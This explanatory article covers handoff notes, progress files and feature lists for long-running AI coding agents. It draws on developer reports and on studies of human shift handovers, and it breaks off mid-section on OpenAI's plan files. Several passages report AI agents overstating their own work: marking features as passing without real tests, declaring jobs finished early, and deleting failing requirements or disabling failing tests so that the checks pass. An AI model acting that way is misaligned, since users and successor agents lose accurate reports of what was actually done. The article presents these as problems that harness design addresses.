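# Structured handoff notes and progress files for long-running AI agents

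## Why a long-running agent needs written notes

A handoff note is text that an AI agent, or someone acting for it, writes so that a later run of the agent can continue the work. Agents need such notes because their language models keep no memory between runs. A later run has access to what an earlier run found, tried or left unfinished only through a file or some other store outside the model. The practice comes mostly from programming, where agents are used most. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in its sample.

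Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model that uses tools on its own in a loop. The model receives an instruction and produces text that includes a request to use a tool, such as opening a file, running a program or searching the web. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and appends the result to the text so far. The model produces its next step from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or something stops it. The harness also supplies the model's instructions, tools and files, and runs the loop. A session is one continuous run of an agent within one context. It ends when the agent finishes, a person or a fault interrupts it, or the harness clears the context.

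The context is the text that a model has before it at a given step, and the context window is the limit on how much text it can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A token averages about three quarters of a word, according to a rule of thumb in PIAIC's introductory course *Agentic Engineering Fundamentals*, so a window of 100,000 tokens holds about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. But the instructions, the contents of every file the agent opens, and the output of every test it runs all take up space in the window. Osmani (2026) points out in *Long-running Agents*, a survey of the field for software engineers, that even a window of a million tokens fills up, and that no window on the field's roadmap would hold a 24-hour run.

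Models get worse at retrieving a particular fact from their context as it grows, even before the window is full. Engineers call this context rot. Anthropic attributes it partly to the transformer architecture, in which every token can attend to every other. A text of n tokens has n² such pairs, so doubling the length quadruples the number of relationships the model has to handle. Training data also contain fewer long texts than short ones. Anthropic says the decline is gradual and appears in all models, though it is milder in some. A larger window therefore postpones the problem, but an agent working for many hours still needs a way to continue with less text than it has produced.

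### Three ways to continue

Compaction means summarising the earlier part of a session so that the same agent can continue with a shorter history. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the harness sends the model the message history to condense. The summary should preserve design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and drop redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. A milder variant clears only old tool results that the agent can fetch again and keeps the rest of the conversation, including the record of each call.

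Compaction keeps the run going without a break, but it can drop a detail that looks trivial at the time of the summary and turns out to matter two hours later. Anthropic advises developers to tune the summarising prompt for completeness first, then for brevity. The losses also accumulate. Osmani describes runs in which the original goal is summarised repeatedly and becomes less accurate each time, and he calls this the most common reason agents do things their users never asked for.

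In a context reset, the harness clears the context entirely and starts a fresh instance, which has only the files and the prompt to work from. The earlier instance is the predecessor, and the new one is the successor. Anthropic's engineers came to rely on resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window, and compaction did not fix this. In a post on having Claude build whole applications unattended, Anthropic explains that compaction preserves continuity but only a reset gives a clean slate, and that a reset depends on a handoff note with enough detail for the successor to continue the work. Anything the predecessor did not write down, such as its reasons for abandoning an approach, is lost unless the files happen to show it. Resets also add complexity, token use and delay to every run.

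The two methods are more alike than this suggests. Anthropic elsewhere describes compaction as opening a new context window with the summary in it, which sounds much like a reset with a short note. Either way, the later work depends on a model's account of its own earlier work. The practical difference is that a compaction summary stays inside the agent's context, where the user may never look at it, while a handoff note is a file that anyone can open and correct. The note also has to make sense to a reader with no other history.

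The remaining option is to keep everything, with the harness writing every event of a run (each message, tool call and result) to a permanent log outside the context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service built on such a log. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log by its identifier and resumes from the last event. The agent can also request a slice of the log, such as the few events leading up to a particular action. (Anthropic calls the log the "session", a word that ordinarily means a single run.) The reason to keep everything is that summarizing and trimming discard tokens irreversibly, and it is hard to know in advance which ones later steps will need.

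If a run has outgrown its context window, its full log will not fit into a successor's window of the same size, so the successor cannot replay all of it at once and has to choose what to read. A bare sequence of events offers little help with that choice because it includes both abandoned and final attempts. A log does allow details to be selected when it is read rather than when it is written, which helps when a neglected detail turns out to matter. It also lets someone compare a note with what actually happened. However, a successor still needs a short account of where the work stands and what comes next.

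### Longer sessions and the handoffs that remain

Newer models need fewer resets. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up work early, and Anthropic dropped resets from the harness, running each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. An agent using a later model, Opus 4.6, worked coherently for over two hours while writing a music production program, in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. Osmani cites a company announcement of more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in internal tests. In June 2026 Anthropic said that its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude model. All of these are a developer's statements about its own products, and the runs with reported figures show what is possible more than what is usual.

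In everyday use, by contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Code works for a median of around 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds the 99.9th percentile, which rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These numbers do not show how long a context lasts, because one session can contain many such stretches. They also measure something different from the hours companies use to describe a task's difficulty, which are the time a person would need. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), for example, reports OpenAI's claim that its agents complete, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

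Longer sessions reduce the number of handoffs but cannot eliminate them, because a session can end before its context window is full. Machines fail, and users close the program and come back the next day. Osmani describes an agent that processes 200 documents over four hours and hits an error on document 201. Without saved state, it has to start again from the first document. Developers have also been giving agents bigger jobs. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes work that spans hours or even days, and calls consistent progress across several context windows an open problem.

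### The files that carry the work

Four kinds of record do most of the carrying:

- A progress file is a handoff note in the form of a running log, which the agent updates in every session.
- A feature list is a machine-readable list of requirements, with a mark of passing or failing against each.
- A commit history is the sequence of saved versions of a project, each with a short message from whoever saved it.
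- A list of verified and unverified claims separates statements backed by a recorded check from statements that rest on the writer's belief, inference or intention.

Git is a program that keeps the past versions of a set of files. A commit is a snapshot of the project at one moment, which Git stores with the date, the author's name, a message, an identifier and a link to the previous commit. Each new commit leaves the earlier ones in place, so anyone can compare two versions line by line or restore the project to an earlier state.

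A successor can trust a commit's snapshot more than its message. The snapshot records exactly what the files contained, but git does not check that the message is true, so a commit labeled "fixed the login bug" may not fix the bug. Similarly, a feature marked as passing in a feature list may have been tested poorly or not at all.

### Two readers, and two ways to fail them

A handoff note serves both the successor and the user who assigned the work and comes back to check its progress. Their needs only partly overlap. The successor can open every file and rerun the tests, but it has no memory of the project. The user remembers what the work is for, and often has preferences that were never written in any file, but has little time to review the evidence.

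Recent products make the user more dependent on what the agent reports. *Chatbots to always-on AI* (Shivam, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, agents that keep working after the user ends the chat or closes the application. The Chinese company DeepSeek says that one person can track only three to five active sessions at a time, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel*. A full log is a poor remedy because, as Osmani warns, someone who scrolls through the record of a whole day's autonomous work will miss what matters.

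A note can fail its reader by leaving out something the reader needs or by stating something false. Anthropic describes an agent that plays the video game Pokémon and keeps tallies, such as that it has been training on Route 1 for the last 1,234 steps and its Pikachu has gained 8 levels towards a target of 10. If the agent had already tried a different route without success and left that out of the note, a successor might try the route again and lose time. If the note gave the gain as 10 levels instead of 8, the successor would stop training and move on to a fight for which its team was too weak. It could check the Pikachu's level in the game, but it would have no reason to do so after reading that the target had been met.

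Both failures have a basis in developers' reports. The warnings about compaction concern omission. On false assertion, Anthropic found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a human observer finds it plainly mediocre. Such praise could end up in a note. The music program, for example, had a recording button that switched on and off when clicked but did not capture sound from the microphone. A second agent, whose job was to test the program, caught this. If the builder had written "audio recording: done" in a progress file, a successor could have clicked the button and seen what seemed to be confirmation. These are engineers' observations of their own systems, and they show that agents sometimes overstate their results but not how often.

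The two failures can also combine. "All tests pass" may be literally true because the predecessor switched off the two tests that failed. If the note doesn't mention the disabled tests, the reader will be misled.

Omissions and false statements in notes need different remedies. A successor that notices a gap can often fill it from the files or the log, though this takes time, and a user who notices one can ask. A false statement gives them no reason to ask, because nothing seems to be missing. Longer notes are less likely to leave something out, but the extra length doesn't make their statements true, and each added statement is another that the writer may not have checked.

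## What theory and studies of human shift handover say

Much of the theory on how people in hospitals, power stations and control rooms hand over unfinished work comes from the study of ordinary conversation. The person taking over has to understand what the person leaving means, and both need a way to tell whether that has happened.

### How people establish that they understand each other

Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that people working together share and know they share. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call the process of adding to it grounding. In one conversation they analyze, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not succeeded in asking his question when he first spoke it, because Barbara had not yet understood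 him.

A contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of understanding, and the speaker registers it. Without that evidence, the speaker cannot know whether the listener understood the remark, heard the words but missed their meaning, or noticed nothing.

Speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as a nod, an answer that fits the question or unbroken attention, rather than simply assuming success when nobody complains. They stop when both sides believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. A nod may be enough for gossip, but in a set of British calls to directory inquiries, where one wrong digit makes the number useless, customers repeated the number back to the operator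 more than 70% of the time.

Speakers also rely on listeners to save effort. Someone who is unsure of a name can offer a guess in a questioning tone and let the other person correct it. In one recorded exchange, a speaker tries "Annegra" and the listener supplies "Allegra". Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimize their combined effort, so speakers often start with something imperfect. A writer has to get the name right without the reader's help.

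How much help is available depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan compare seven media by eight properties, which they call constraints. Face-to-face conversation has six of them. Letters and email have only the other two, and so does a handoff note.

| Property | What it means | Face to face | Handoff note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both parties share the same surroundings | Yes | No, although the successor later opens the same files |
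| Visibility | They can see each other | Yes | No |
| Audibility | They speak, and can hear timing and intonation | Yes | No |
| Cotemporality | One receives a message at about the time the other produces it | Yes | No |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | No |
| Sequentiality | Their turns cannot get out of order | Yes | No |
| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over the message | No | Yes |
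| Revisability | The sender can change the message privately before sending it | No | Yes |

The last two properties are useful because a successor can reread the note in the middle of its work, and a predecessor can check a draft against the files before its session ends. A writer can also pause to think without seeming to have finished, as a speaker might. But email is harder to understand because the reader has to imagine the context in which the sender wrote. Correcting a misunderstanding also takes much more effort when it depends on the other person, so Clark and Brennan expect writers to work harder to prevent mistakes.

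The writer of a letter can receive a reply and answer it, but a predecessor whose session has ended cannot, so the acceptance phase never takes place. The successor may believe that it has understood the note, but the predecessor cannot learn this or correct a misreading. Strictly speaking, the two cannot meet the grounding criterion, because it requires both to believe that the successor has understood. The successor can only check its reading against the files, the tests and the log, if the harness keeps one, and it cannot learn from these what an ambiguous sentence was supposed to mean.

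### The agreement to keep common ground in repair

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended this theory from conversation to joint work such as surgery, flying and relay races. They propose that people who work together enter a basic compact, a usually unspoken agreement. Each party agrees to give up some of its own short-term goals, acknowledge messages, behave predictably and tell the others before dropping out. They also agree to look for losses of common ground and repair them.

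Klein and colleagues give the example of a two-car convoy. Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice, who has to slow down and avoid a shorter but more complicated route. If a third person made the arrangement and neither driver confirmed it with the other, Bob may think Alice is lost when she takes side streets, and Alice may think Bob no longer needs her when he takes a wrong turn. They conclude that a compact is difficult to arrange by proxy.

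Successive sessions of an agent fit this theory only partly. Klein and colleagues require each party's actions to depend on the other's, but a successor cannot affect a session that is over. The duties of the compact therefore have to be split, because the predecessor can only try to prevent misunderstandings and the successor can only detect and repair them. A user and an agent who are active over the same days can still keep the compact in both directions if the agent reports changes and the user can respond.

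The theory also helps to show which knowledge a note needs to carry. Klein and colleagues, following Clark, divide common ground into three parts:

- what the parties knew before they started, including the conventions of their trade
- the events of the work so far
- the current state of the work, as far as everyone can see it.

A successor running on the same model with the same instructions already has most of the first part and can inspect the third in the files, but it lacks the second. A note that mostly describes what the code now contains may therefore repeat what the successor could find for itself and leave out why the predecessor rejected another design.

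Klein and colleagues identify confusion over who knows what as a frequent reason teams lose common ground. One person assumes that another knows something. The other doesn't know it, or know that he is supposed to, so he never asks, and the first person takes his silence as confirmation. In one of their cases, Gary arranged for his colleague Dave to repeat a talk in Vienna and asked an associate to send Dave "the presentation". She sent the slides, but Gary had meant everything he used in the talk, including a text file with an exercise for the audience. Dave confirmed that he had received the materials, and they discovered the misunderstanding only when Gary happened to stop by the day before Dave was due to leave.

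A more serious case occurred on a flight from Dallas to Miami. An airline dispatcher rerouted the aircraft around a line of thunderstorms, with the agreement of the captain and the first air traffic control center. The next center rejected the change and put the flight back on its original route. The captain accepted this because he assumed the controller knew about the storms. The dispatcher, who was handling about 30 other aircraft, thought the matter was closed. The aircraft was trapped south of the storms, circled until it ran low on fuel, and then flew through the weather to land.

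One center had passed the new route to the next without giving the reason for it. A coding agent could make the same mistake if its predecessor departed from the specification to avoid a bug in a library and recorded only the new design. The successor might well "correct" the design to match the specification.

Klein and colleagues doubt that asking people to report back what they understood would generally solve the problem, because people do this mostly when they are already unsure. In the Vienna case, they think it would have helped more if Gary had explained his goal, which was for Dave to be able to run the same program. A handoff note can likewise state the goal of the work. They also warn that no amount of documentation will prevent every breakdown, and that teams do better to expect breakdowns and watch for signs of them.

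### What a written report leaves out

People who work side by side learn a lot about each other's progress without being told. In *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, Gutwin and Greenberg (2001) call this workspace awareness, which they define as an up-to-the-moment understanding of how another person is interacting with a shared workspace. It covers where others are working, what they are doing and what they will do next. People use it to coordinate, anticipate each other and notice when someone needs help.

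Gutwin and Greenberg's theory concerns groups of two to five people who work at the same time, in different places, through shared software. One example is an electronic whiteboard on which each person can scroll to a different part of the drawing. People see a moving pointer instead of a partner's hands and body, hear nothing, and have to ask what the partner is doing. Gutwin and Greenberg give three reasons for this loss of information. The equipment transmits only a fraction of what people would perceive in a room, actions on a computer produce less information than physical actions do, and the software often fails to display even the information it has.

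This theory concerns real-time settings, but the third reason applies especially strongly to a user who returns to an agent after several hours. The harness can record every command and result, but the user usually reads a short account that the agent has selected from that record.

Gutwin and Greenberg also describe human factors researcher Mica Endsley's three-stage definition of awareness, in which a person perceives the relevant elements of a situation, understands what they mean and predicts what will happen next. Someone watching the agent work might see a test fail six times, pass once and never run again, and draw their own conclusions. A reader told only that "the test passes" gets the agent's understanding without the perceptions behind it, and so has little basis for a different prediction.

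Missing information can be hard to notice, even on a live display. Klein and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots had programmed altitude limits for a landing and then had to enter a change of runway. The flight computer accepted the new runway and deleted the altitude limits. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the 14 who did notice were too late to keep within the limits. A user reading a progress file may be even less likely to notice that a requirement from last week is no longer there.

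An automatic system can also hide growing difficulty by compensating for it. If ice builds up on a wing, the autopilot may compensate more and more until it can do no more, and the crew then takes over an aircraft that is suddenly hard to fly. A human copilot would probably have mentioned the extra effort. A report that lists only results also hides difficulty, because a feature appears as finished whether it worked the first time or barely worked after ten repairs.

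Making information available does not ensure that the recipient notices it. In a military exercise that Klein and colleagues describe, a brigade commander saw an important event appear on the large display he shared with his staff. He radioed one of them about it because he could not tell from the display whether the man had seen it. Similarly, an agent that writes a warning in a file should not assume that its user has seen it.

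Carroll, Rosson and colleagues (2005) argue that shared knowledge is not enough to support awareness in realistically complex work, because people share activities and not just concepts. Their framework adds communities of practice, social capital and human development to common ground. If they are right, someone who reads even a complete and accurate report would be less well informed than someone who took part in the work.

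### What experienced people do at a change of shift

*Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) compares handovers in space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, a railroad dispatch center and an ambulance dispatch center, based on 422 hours of observation. Handovers typically lasted 1 to 5 minutes in ambulance dispatching and 10 to 15 minutes in the nuclear plants. The researchers looked for 21 strategies and found 19 in at least one setting.

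Every handover observed was a two-way, face-to-face conversation. Only mission control staff wrote a summary beforehand, a single paragraph in the log, to prepare for the conversation. An agent's note has to convey everything without a conversation.

Several of the strategies have a workable equivalent between agent sessions:

- **Stating a position on possible changes of plan.** Mission control staff did this in every observed handover. One outgoing controller held that a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be off during reentry, and his successor was then ready to defend that view if someone reopened the question.
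- **Reading the recent history.** Incoming staff in all four settings looked through log entries, usually before the conversation.
- **Checking the present state.** Nuclear operators "walked the board", reviewing the control panels and alarms. A successor can open the files and run the program.
- **Passing on informal annotations.** Ambulance dispatchers marked crews' meal breaks on a paper form that stayed at the desk. Such details were too minor for the official record but kept the work from being disrupted.
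- **Delaying the handover at a critical moment.** Staff finished short activities before they left. In one exceptional case in mission control, the delay lasted several hours because nobody had definitively diagnosed a fault. A harness can likewise wait for a stable point before it ends a session, if enough of the context window remains.
- **Making it clear who is responsible.** In the nuclear plants the incoming operator took the outgoing operator's seat. A harness can achieve this by closing one session before it starts the next.

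Other strategies need the outgoing person to be present:

- **Questions during the handover**, which staff in all four settings asked.
- **Topics raised by the person taking over**, which reduce the chance that the outgoing person will forget something.
- **Reading information back for correction.** A successor can write out its understanding of a note, but the writer cannot confirm it.
- **Staying to watch the successor start work.** Mission control scheduled an hour of overlap for this. Staff elsewhere stayed informally if the situation was unusual or the newcomer needed training.
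- **Correcting an update that one overhears.** In mission control the outgoing shift could hear the new shift's briefings and put misunderstandings right immediately. Another agent or the user can read a note, but neither has the writer's knowledge of what happened.

Losing questions matters because some of them check for errors. Observers counted 75 questions during 16 handovers in mission control. Eight sought to detect errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?", and the rest asked for updates, details or confirmation. The eight error-checking questions were few, but they were the ones that could expose a confident statement with little evidence for it.

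Patterson and colleagues also regard a handover as an opportunity to catch mistakes. Earlier research found that the incoming person's fresh perspective makes it easier to detect fixation errors, in which people hold on to an assessment after evidence contradicts it.

Ambulance dispatchers' handovers suggest that a short note can safely omit what the reader can easily see elsewhere. Outgoing dispatchers did not normally repeat vehicle locations because a map showed them. They mentioned where the map was wrong and things it did not show, such as a broken stretcher. By analogy, a coding agent need not describe every file, but it should warn of a test that passes for the wrong reason. Patterson and colleagues had a related reservation about automatic logs, which did not single out significant changes, unexpected events or urgent priorities. They recommended using such logs to supplement a human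 update, not to replace it.

The study describes what experienced staff did, but Patterson and colleagues did not measure the effect of any strategy. The observers had mostly collected their data for other purposes. The only two strategies the observers never saw were reading information back and covering topics in a fixed order. Both became part of the best-known hospital handover program, which did measure errors.

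### A structured handover in nine hospitals

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied residents (doctors in specialist training) at nine hospitals. They measured medical errors, preventable adverse events (avoidable harm caused by medical care) and miscommunications, and recorded how residents spent their time. According to The Hospitalist's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors*, the handoff program ran in pediatric departments in the United States and Canada from 2011 through 2013, in groups of 36 to 182 residents.

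The program centered on I-PASS, a mnemonic for spoken and written handovers. The I stands for how ill the patient is, the P for a summary of the case, the A for a to-do list, the first S for awareness of the situation and plans for what might go wrong, and the second S for "synthesis by receiver", in which the doctor taking over restates the information. This last step resembles Clark and Brennan's acceptance phase, but the program made it compulsory rather than leaving it to habit.

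*Multicenter Quality Improvement Project Resulted in a 23% Reduction in Medical Errors* (Critical Care Alert, 2015) reports that medical errors per patient fell by 23% and preventable adverse events per patient by 30% after the hospitals introduced the program. *I-PASS Reduces Medical Errors During Patient Handoffs* adds that the time residents spent with families and at computers did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that errors fell simply because doctors had more time for their patients.

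Starmer and colleagues compared the same hospitals before and after the program was introduced, so we cannot tell whether the program caused the whole improvement. The comparison controls for permanent differences between hospitals, but not for other changes over the same period. A new computer system, better staffing or greater attention to safety could also have reduced errors. Improvement at several hospitals makes a purely local cause less plausible, but a trend that affected all of them could still have contributed.

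Even if the program caused the improvement, the mnemonic may not account for most of it. Hospitals also trained residents in communication, had senior doctors observe handovers and ran a campaign to keep the practice going. The share of residents who reported receiving handover training rose from 60.3% to 98.9%, and the share who rated that training as very good or excellent rose from 27.8% to 72.2%. AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety site of a US government health agency, calls I-PASS the gold standard and attributes the improvement to very high engagement by residents.

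For agents, this is encouraging evidence for structured handovers as a whole, but much weaker evidence for any particular template. A progress file with the five I-PASS headings would copy the easiest part of the program. The nearest equivalent to "synthesis by receiver" would be for the successor agent to state its understanding of the situation and compare it with the files before changing anything.

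### Statements that outlive their evidence

Hospital handovers also show how a recorded statement can mislead people after the situation has changed. Patterson and colleagues describe wards where each outgoing nurse taped a report for the next shift. The nurses shared one recorder, and some recorded well before their shift ended to avoid waiting for it, so a patient's state could change before the next nurse heard the report. Nurses often listened in a room without charts or computers, where they could not easily check the report against other information.

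A false entry can survive in a similar way. In 1995 a surgical team in Tampa amputated the wrong leg of a patient named Willie King. A clerk had entered the incorrect leg, and the handoff from one nurse to another left out that the entry was wrong. Patterson and colleagues cite this omission as one of several contributing factors.

Electronic patient records let a doctor write a daily note by copying yesterday's text and editing what has changed, which makes it easy to repeat an old statement under a new date. Suppose one doctor listens to a patient's chest on Monday and writes "lungs clear", and a colleague copies the sentence on Tuesday and Wednesday. Wednesday's note has that day's date and the colleague's signature, but the finding comes from Monday's examination. A reader who checks Tuesday's note will find the same sentence and may take it for a second observation.

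This is probably the closest human parallel to a progress file that an agent rewrites in every session. "Login works" may have been true when the first session tested it, but if three later sessions copy the line while changing the code around it, it becomes stale. Copying can also make the claim look better supported than it is, because four versions of the file now contain it.

### Where the comparison with agents holds

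The parallel between human and agent handoffs is strongest in the kinds of information a newcomer needs. Patterson and colleagues list the known problems caused by poor handovers in mission control, which include a wrong picture of the system's state, dropped or repeated work, and unwarranted changes to goals or plans. An agent's successor can run into each of these problems because it too acts on an incomplete account of events it did not witness. Recording the purpose of the work, the reasons behind decisions, and what to do if something fails should help a successor as it helps a controller.

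The human studies assume more continuity than AI agents have. A railroad dispatcher who comes on duty has usually worked at the same desk before and remembers its peculiarities. A successor agent has no such memory, so it cannot recognize that a description conflicts with how the system behaved last week. The user may be the only participant with that kind of memory. Mission control's on-call staff had a comparable role, and they received a 15-minute update every day so that they could take over quickly if needed. Short, regular updates may prepare a user better than one long report at the end.

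The benefit of fresh eyes is also less certain when the successor runs on the same model as its predecessor, because it has the same gaps in knowledge and the same tendencies, and may find a mistaken explanation just as persuasive. A fresh context should still make some errors easier to see. If the predecessor misjudged a problem because its context was full of output from a failed approach, the successor starts without that influence, though a note that presents the misjudgment as fact can still mislead it. A different model or a person would be a more independent check.

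Two instances of a model have the same training, so they are likely to use abbreviations and technical terms in the same way, and a terse note may be clear enough to the successor. The user lacks that common ground and may find the same note nearly unreadable if they were away while the agent invented names for the parts of its plan.

Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no automation then available or in prospect could enter fully into a basic compact, because it interpreted language literally and missed nuance. Language models have weakened that objection considerably. The predecessor's absence is harder to solve, although it is partly a design choice. Software could keep the predecessor's session open with some of its context window unused, start the successor, and let the two exchange questions before the first session closes. That would reproduce mission control's hour of overlap,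 but it would require running two instances for a while.

Where no such overlap exists, the successor can often check the predecessor's claims by rerunning a test, which takes seconds. Hospital staff mostly lack this option, since a nurse cannot repeat an operation to find out whether the previous shift described it correctly. For claims that can be tested, the successor can answer "Do you know that for sure?" without the predecessor. The answer is only as reliable as the test, and the faulty recording button in Anthropic's music program would have passed any test that merely clicked on it. A successor also cannot rerun a conversation in which the user explained what he wanted, so a misreported preference may stand until the user notices it.

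## What developers report: progress files, feature lists and commit histories

In November 2025, Anthropic's engineers, who also had shift work in mind, published a harness built around files that each session leaves for the next. Their main example was a clone of claude.ai, the company's chat website. Claude Opus 4.5 did not produce a production-quality application when they gave it only the request to build the clone and ran it in a loop with compaction.

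### Two ways the work went wrong

The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context partway through. The next session would start with a half-built feature and no notes on it, so the agent had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time getting the basic application to run again. Compaction did not prevent this, because the summary did not always include clear instructions.

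The other failure came later in a project. After several features had been built, a new session would see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job done. A project's files contain only what earlier sessions built, so an agent that judges by the files alone is unlikely to notice a missing feature. For example, it could mistake an application that accepts a question and shows a reply for a finished clone of claude.ai if nobody has written down what else the clone should do.

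Developers still disagree about who should decide that a job is finished. A commentator told VentureBeat that two of the biggest AI labs released the same command within days of each other but reached different conclusions about this.

### What the first session leaves behind

The harness devotes its first session to preparation. Anthropic calls the agent in this session the initializer and the agent in every later session the coding agent, although the two differ only in their opening prompt. The tools, the standing instructions and the rest of the harness are the same. The initializer produces:

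- `init.sh`, a script that starts the application's development server, so that later sessions don't have to work out how to run it
- `claude-progress.txt`, a log of what each session has done
- `feature_list.json`, the list of requirements
- a first Git commit, which shows what files the initializer added.

For the claude.ai clone, the feature list ran to more than 200 entries. Slightly shortened, the entry that Anthropic published as an example is:

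```json
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "New chat button creates a fresh conversation",
  "steps": [
    "Open the main page",
    "Click 'New Chat'",
    "Check that a new conversation exists",
    "Check for the welcome screen",
    "Check that the sidebar lists the conversation"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

The entry is written in JSON, a standard data format that programs can read. Every entry starts with `passes` set to false, which at first means only that the feature hasn't been built. If 60 of 200 features work, an agent in a later session can see from the list that 140 don't work yet. The list is the harness's main protection against an agent declaring the job done too early.

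The protection depends on the quality of the list, which is a model's interpretation of what the user asked for. Anthropic later explained that this harness needed a detailed specification from the user upfront, but the initializer still decided how to divide it into features. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk about their work at Anthropic, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) add that an initializer that listed hundreds of features could force later sessions to carry out its mistaken design decisions. In a later harness, Anthropic's engineers used a planner that described the product but left most technical details open, because an early technical error would spread through everything built on it.

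### What each later session does

A coding session starts by finding out where the project stands, and it changes nothing until it has done so. In Anthropic's account the steps are:

1. Check which directory it is working in, since it may edit only the files there.
2. Read the progress file and the recent Git log (the last 20 commits, in the published example).
3. Read the feature list and choose the most important feature that doesn't pass yet.
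4. Start the application with `init.sh` and test that the basics still work. For the clone, this meant opening a new chat, sending a message and receiving a reply.
5. Build the chosen feature and no other.
6. Test the feature from end to end, as a user would.
7. Mark it as passing, commit the code with a descriptive message, and add a summary to the progress file.

The fourth step catches bugs that the previous agent left behind without recording them. If the new agent started on a feature instead, it would probably make an existing problem worse. Like nuclear operators' review of the control panels before they take over, the step doesn't rely on the predecessor's account. But it covers only a few basic functions. If the agent only sends one message and checks for a reply, a bug in exporting old conversations could go unnoticed for many sessions.

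Anthropic limited each session to one feature because agents tended to attempt everything at once, and it called this limit critical. A smaller task is more likely to leave enough room in the context window to finish, test and document the work. If the session still fails, the next one starts with one unfinished feature instead of several.

The sixth step addresses Claude's tendency to mark features as complete without testing them properly. It would run unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, or send a request directly to the server, but miss that the feature didn't work for someone using the website. The engineers therefore gave it Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser, and explicitly told it to test as a human user would. Anthropic says this improved performance dramatically, but gives no figures. Claude could not see the browser's built-in alert boxes through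 Puppeteer, and features that used them tended to have more bugs. Claude could therefore mark a feature as passing in good faith when it had a bug that Claude couldn't see.

Anthropic wants the code at the end of a session to be orderly, documented and free of major bugs, so that a developer could merge it into the main version of the project and the next person could begin a new feature without first cleaning up the code. Besides providing messages, the commits let an agent that has broken something return to the last working version.

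Prabaker and Wilson are more specific about the log's contents. They recommend timestamped entries on what the agent tried, what bug turned up in testing, what fix it applied, whether the fix worked, and the resulting state of the project. They also keep a description of the project and its file structure, which the agent updates as the project changes. They report that these two records are enough for their team to continue such projects by hand or with Claude Code.

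The procedure is slow. *Autonomous Coding Agent Demo*, a software package that follows the same pattern, comes with an estimate of 5 to 15 minutes for each coding session. At one feature per session, 200 features would take between 17 and 50 hours. The user can stop the program at any time and resume with the same command. When it restarts, the agent looks for `feature_list.json`. If the file exists, the agent continues the earlier run by reading the progress file and moving on to the next failing feature. Because the agent updates the list after each feature, a user who interrupts it should lose little more than the feature in progress.

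### Why the records have different formats

In its guide to prompting the Claude 4 models, Anthropic recommends a structured format such as JSON for test results and task status, free text for progress notes, and Git for checkpoints. A structured file helps show the model what information it has to supply. Free text suits general progress and context because they have no fixed format.

The guide contains a sample progress log. Condensed a little, it is:

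```text
Session 3
- Fixed: login token validation
- Updated: user model, to cover edge cases
- Next: find out why test 2 (user_management) fails
- Do not remove tests; functionality could go missing
```

This log is enough for a successor to start work within seconds, but it omits what the edge cases were and what the agent has already tried on test 2. Its first line records a fix without the test that confirmed it. The entry would need at least the failed attempts and the results to meet Prabaker and Wilson's standard.

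The same guide pairs the log with a status file that lists tests as passing, failing or not started and gives the totals (150, 25 and 25 of 200). These three values are more informative than the true or false used in the November harness, where a feature that nobody has started looks the same as one that has broken. However, an agent that changes one entry must also update the totals, or they will no longer match the entries. A program that counts the entries would avoid this.

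Anthropic's engineers tried different formats for the requirements file and chose JSON because the model was less likely to inappropriately change or overwrite it than a Markdown file. Markdown is plain text with simple marks for headings, lists and checkboxes, and people find it easier to read than JSON. The engineers did not publish the experiments or explain the difference. The reason may be that a model treats a Markdown list as prose to improve and a JSON file as data with a fixed form.

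An agent that deletes a failing feature from the list makes the project look closer to complete without doing any work, and its successor will not know that the requirement existed unless it compares old versions of the file in Git. The harness therefore also instructs the coding agent to change only the `passes` field, with a warning that removing or editing tests is "unacceptable". Prabaker and Wilson caution that using JSON does not itself prevent destructive edits. An instruction does not prevent them either, but a harness could enforce the rule by comparing each new version of the list with the previous one and rejecting changes to anything except `passes`.

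### OpenAI's plan files

OpenAI, which develops the programming agent Codex, has published a scheme that puts nearly everything into one document, called an ExecPlan. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* requires the agent to write the plan for a reader who knows nothing about the project and has only the plan and the current files. It should always be possible to restart the work from the plan alone.

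An ExecPlan begins with its purpose, which is what a user will be able to do after the change and how to see it working. It then describes the relevant files, the steps to take, the exact commands to run and the results to expect. Four sections must stay current as the work proceeds:

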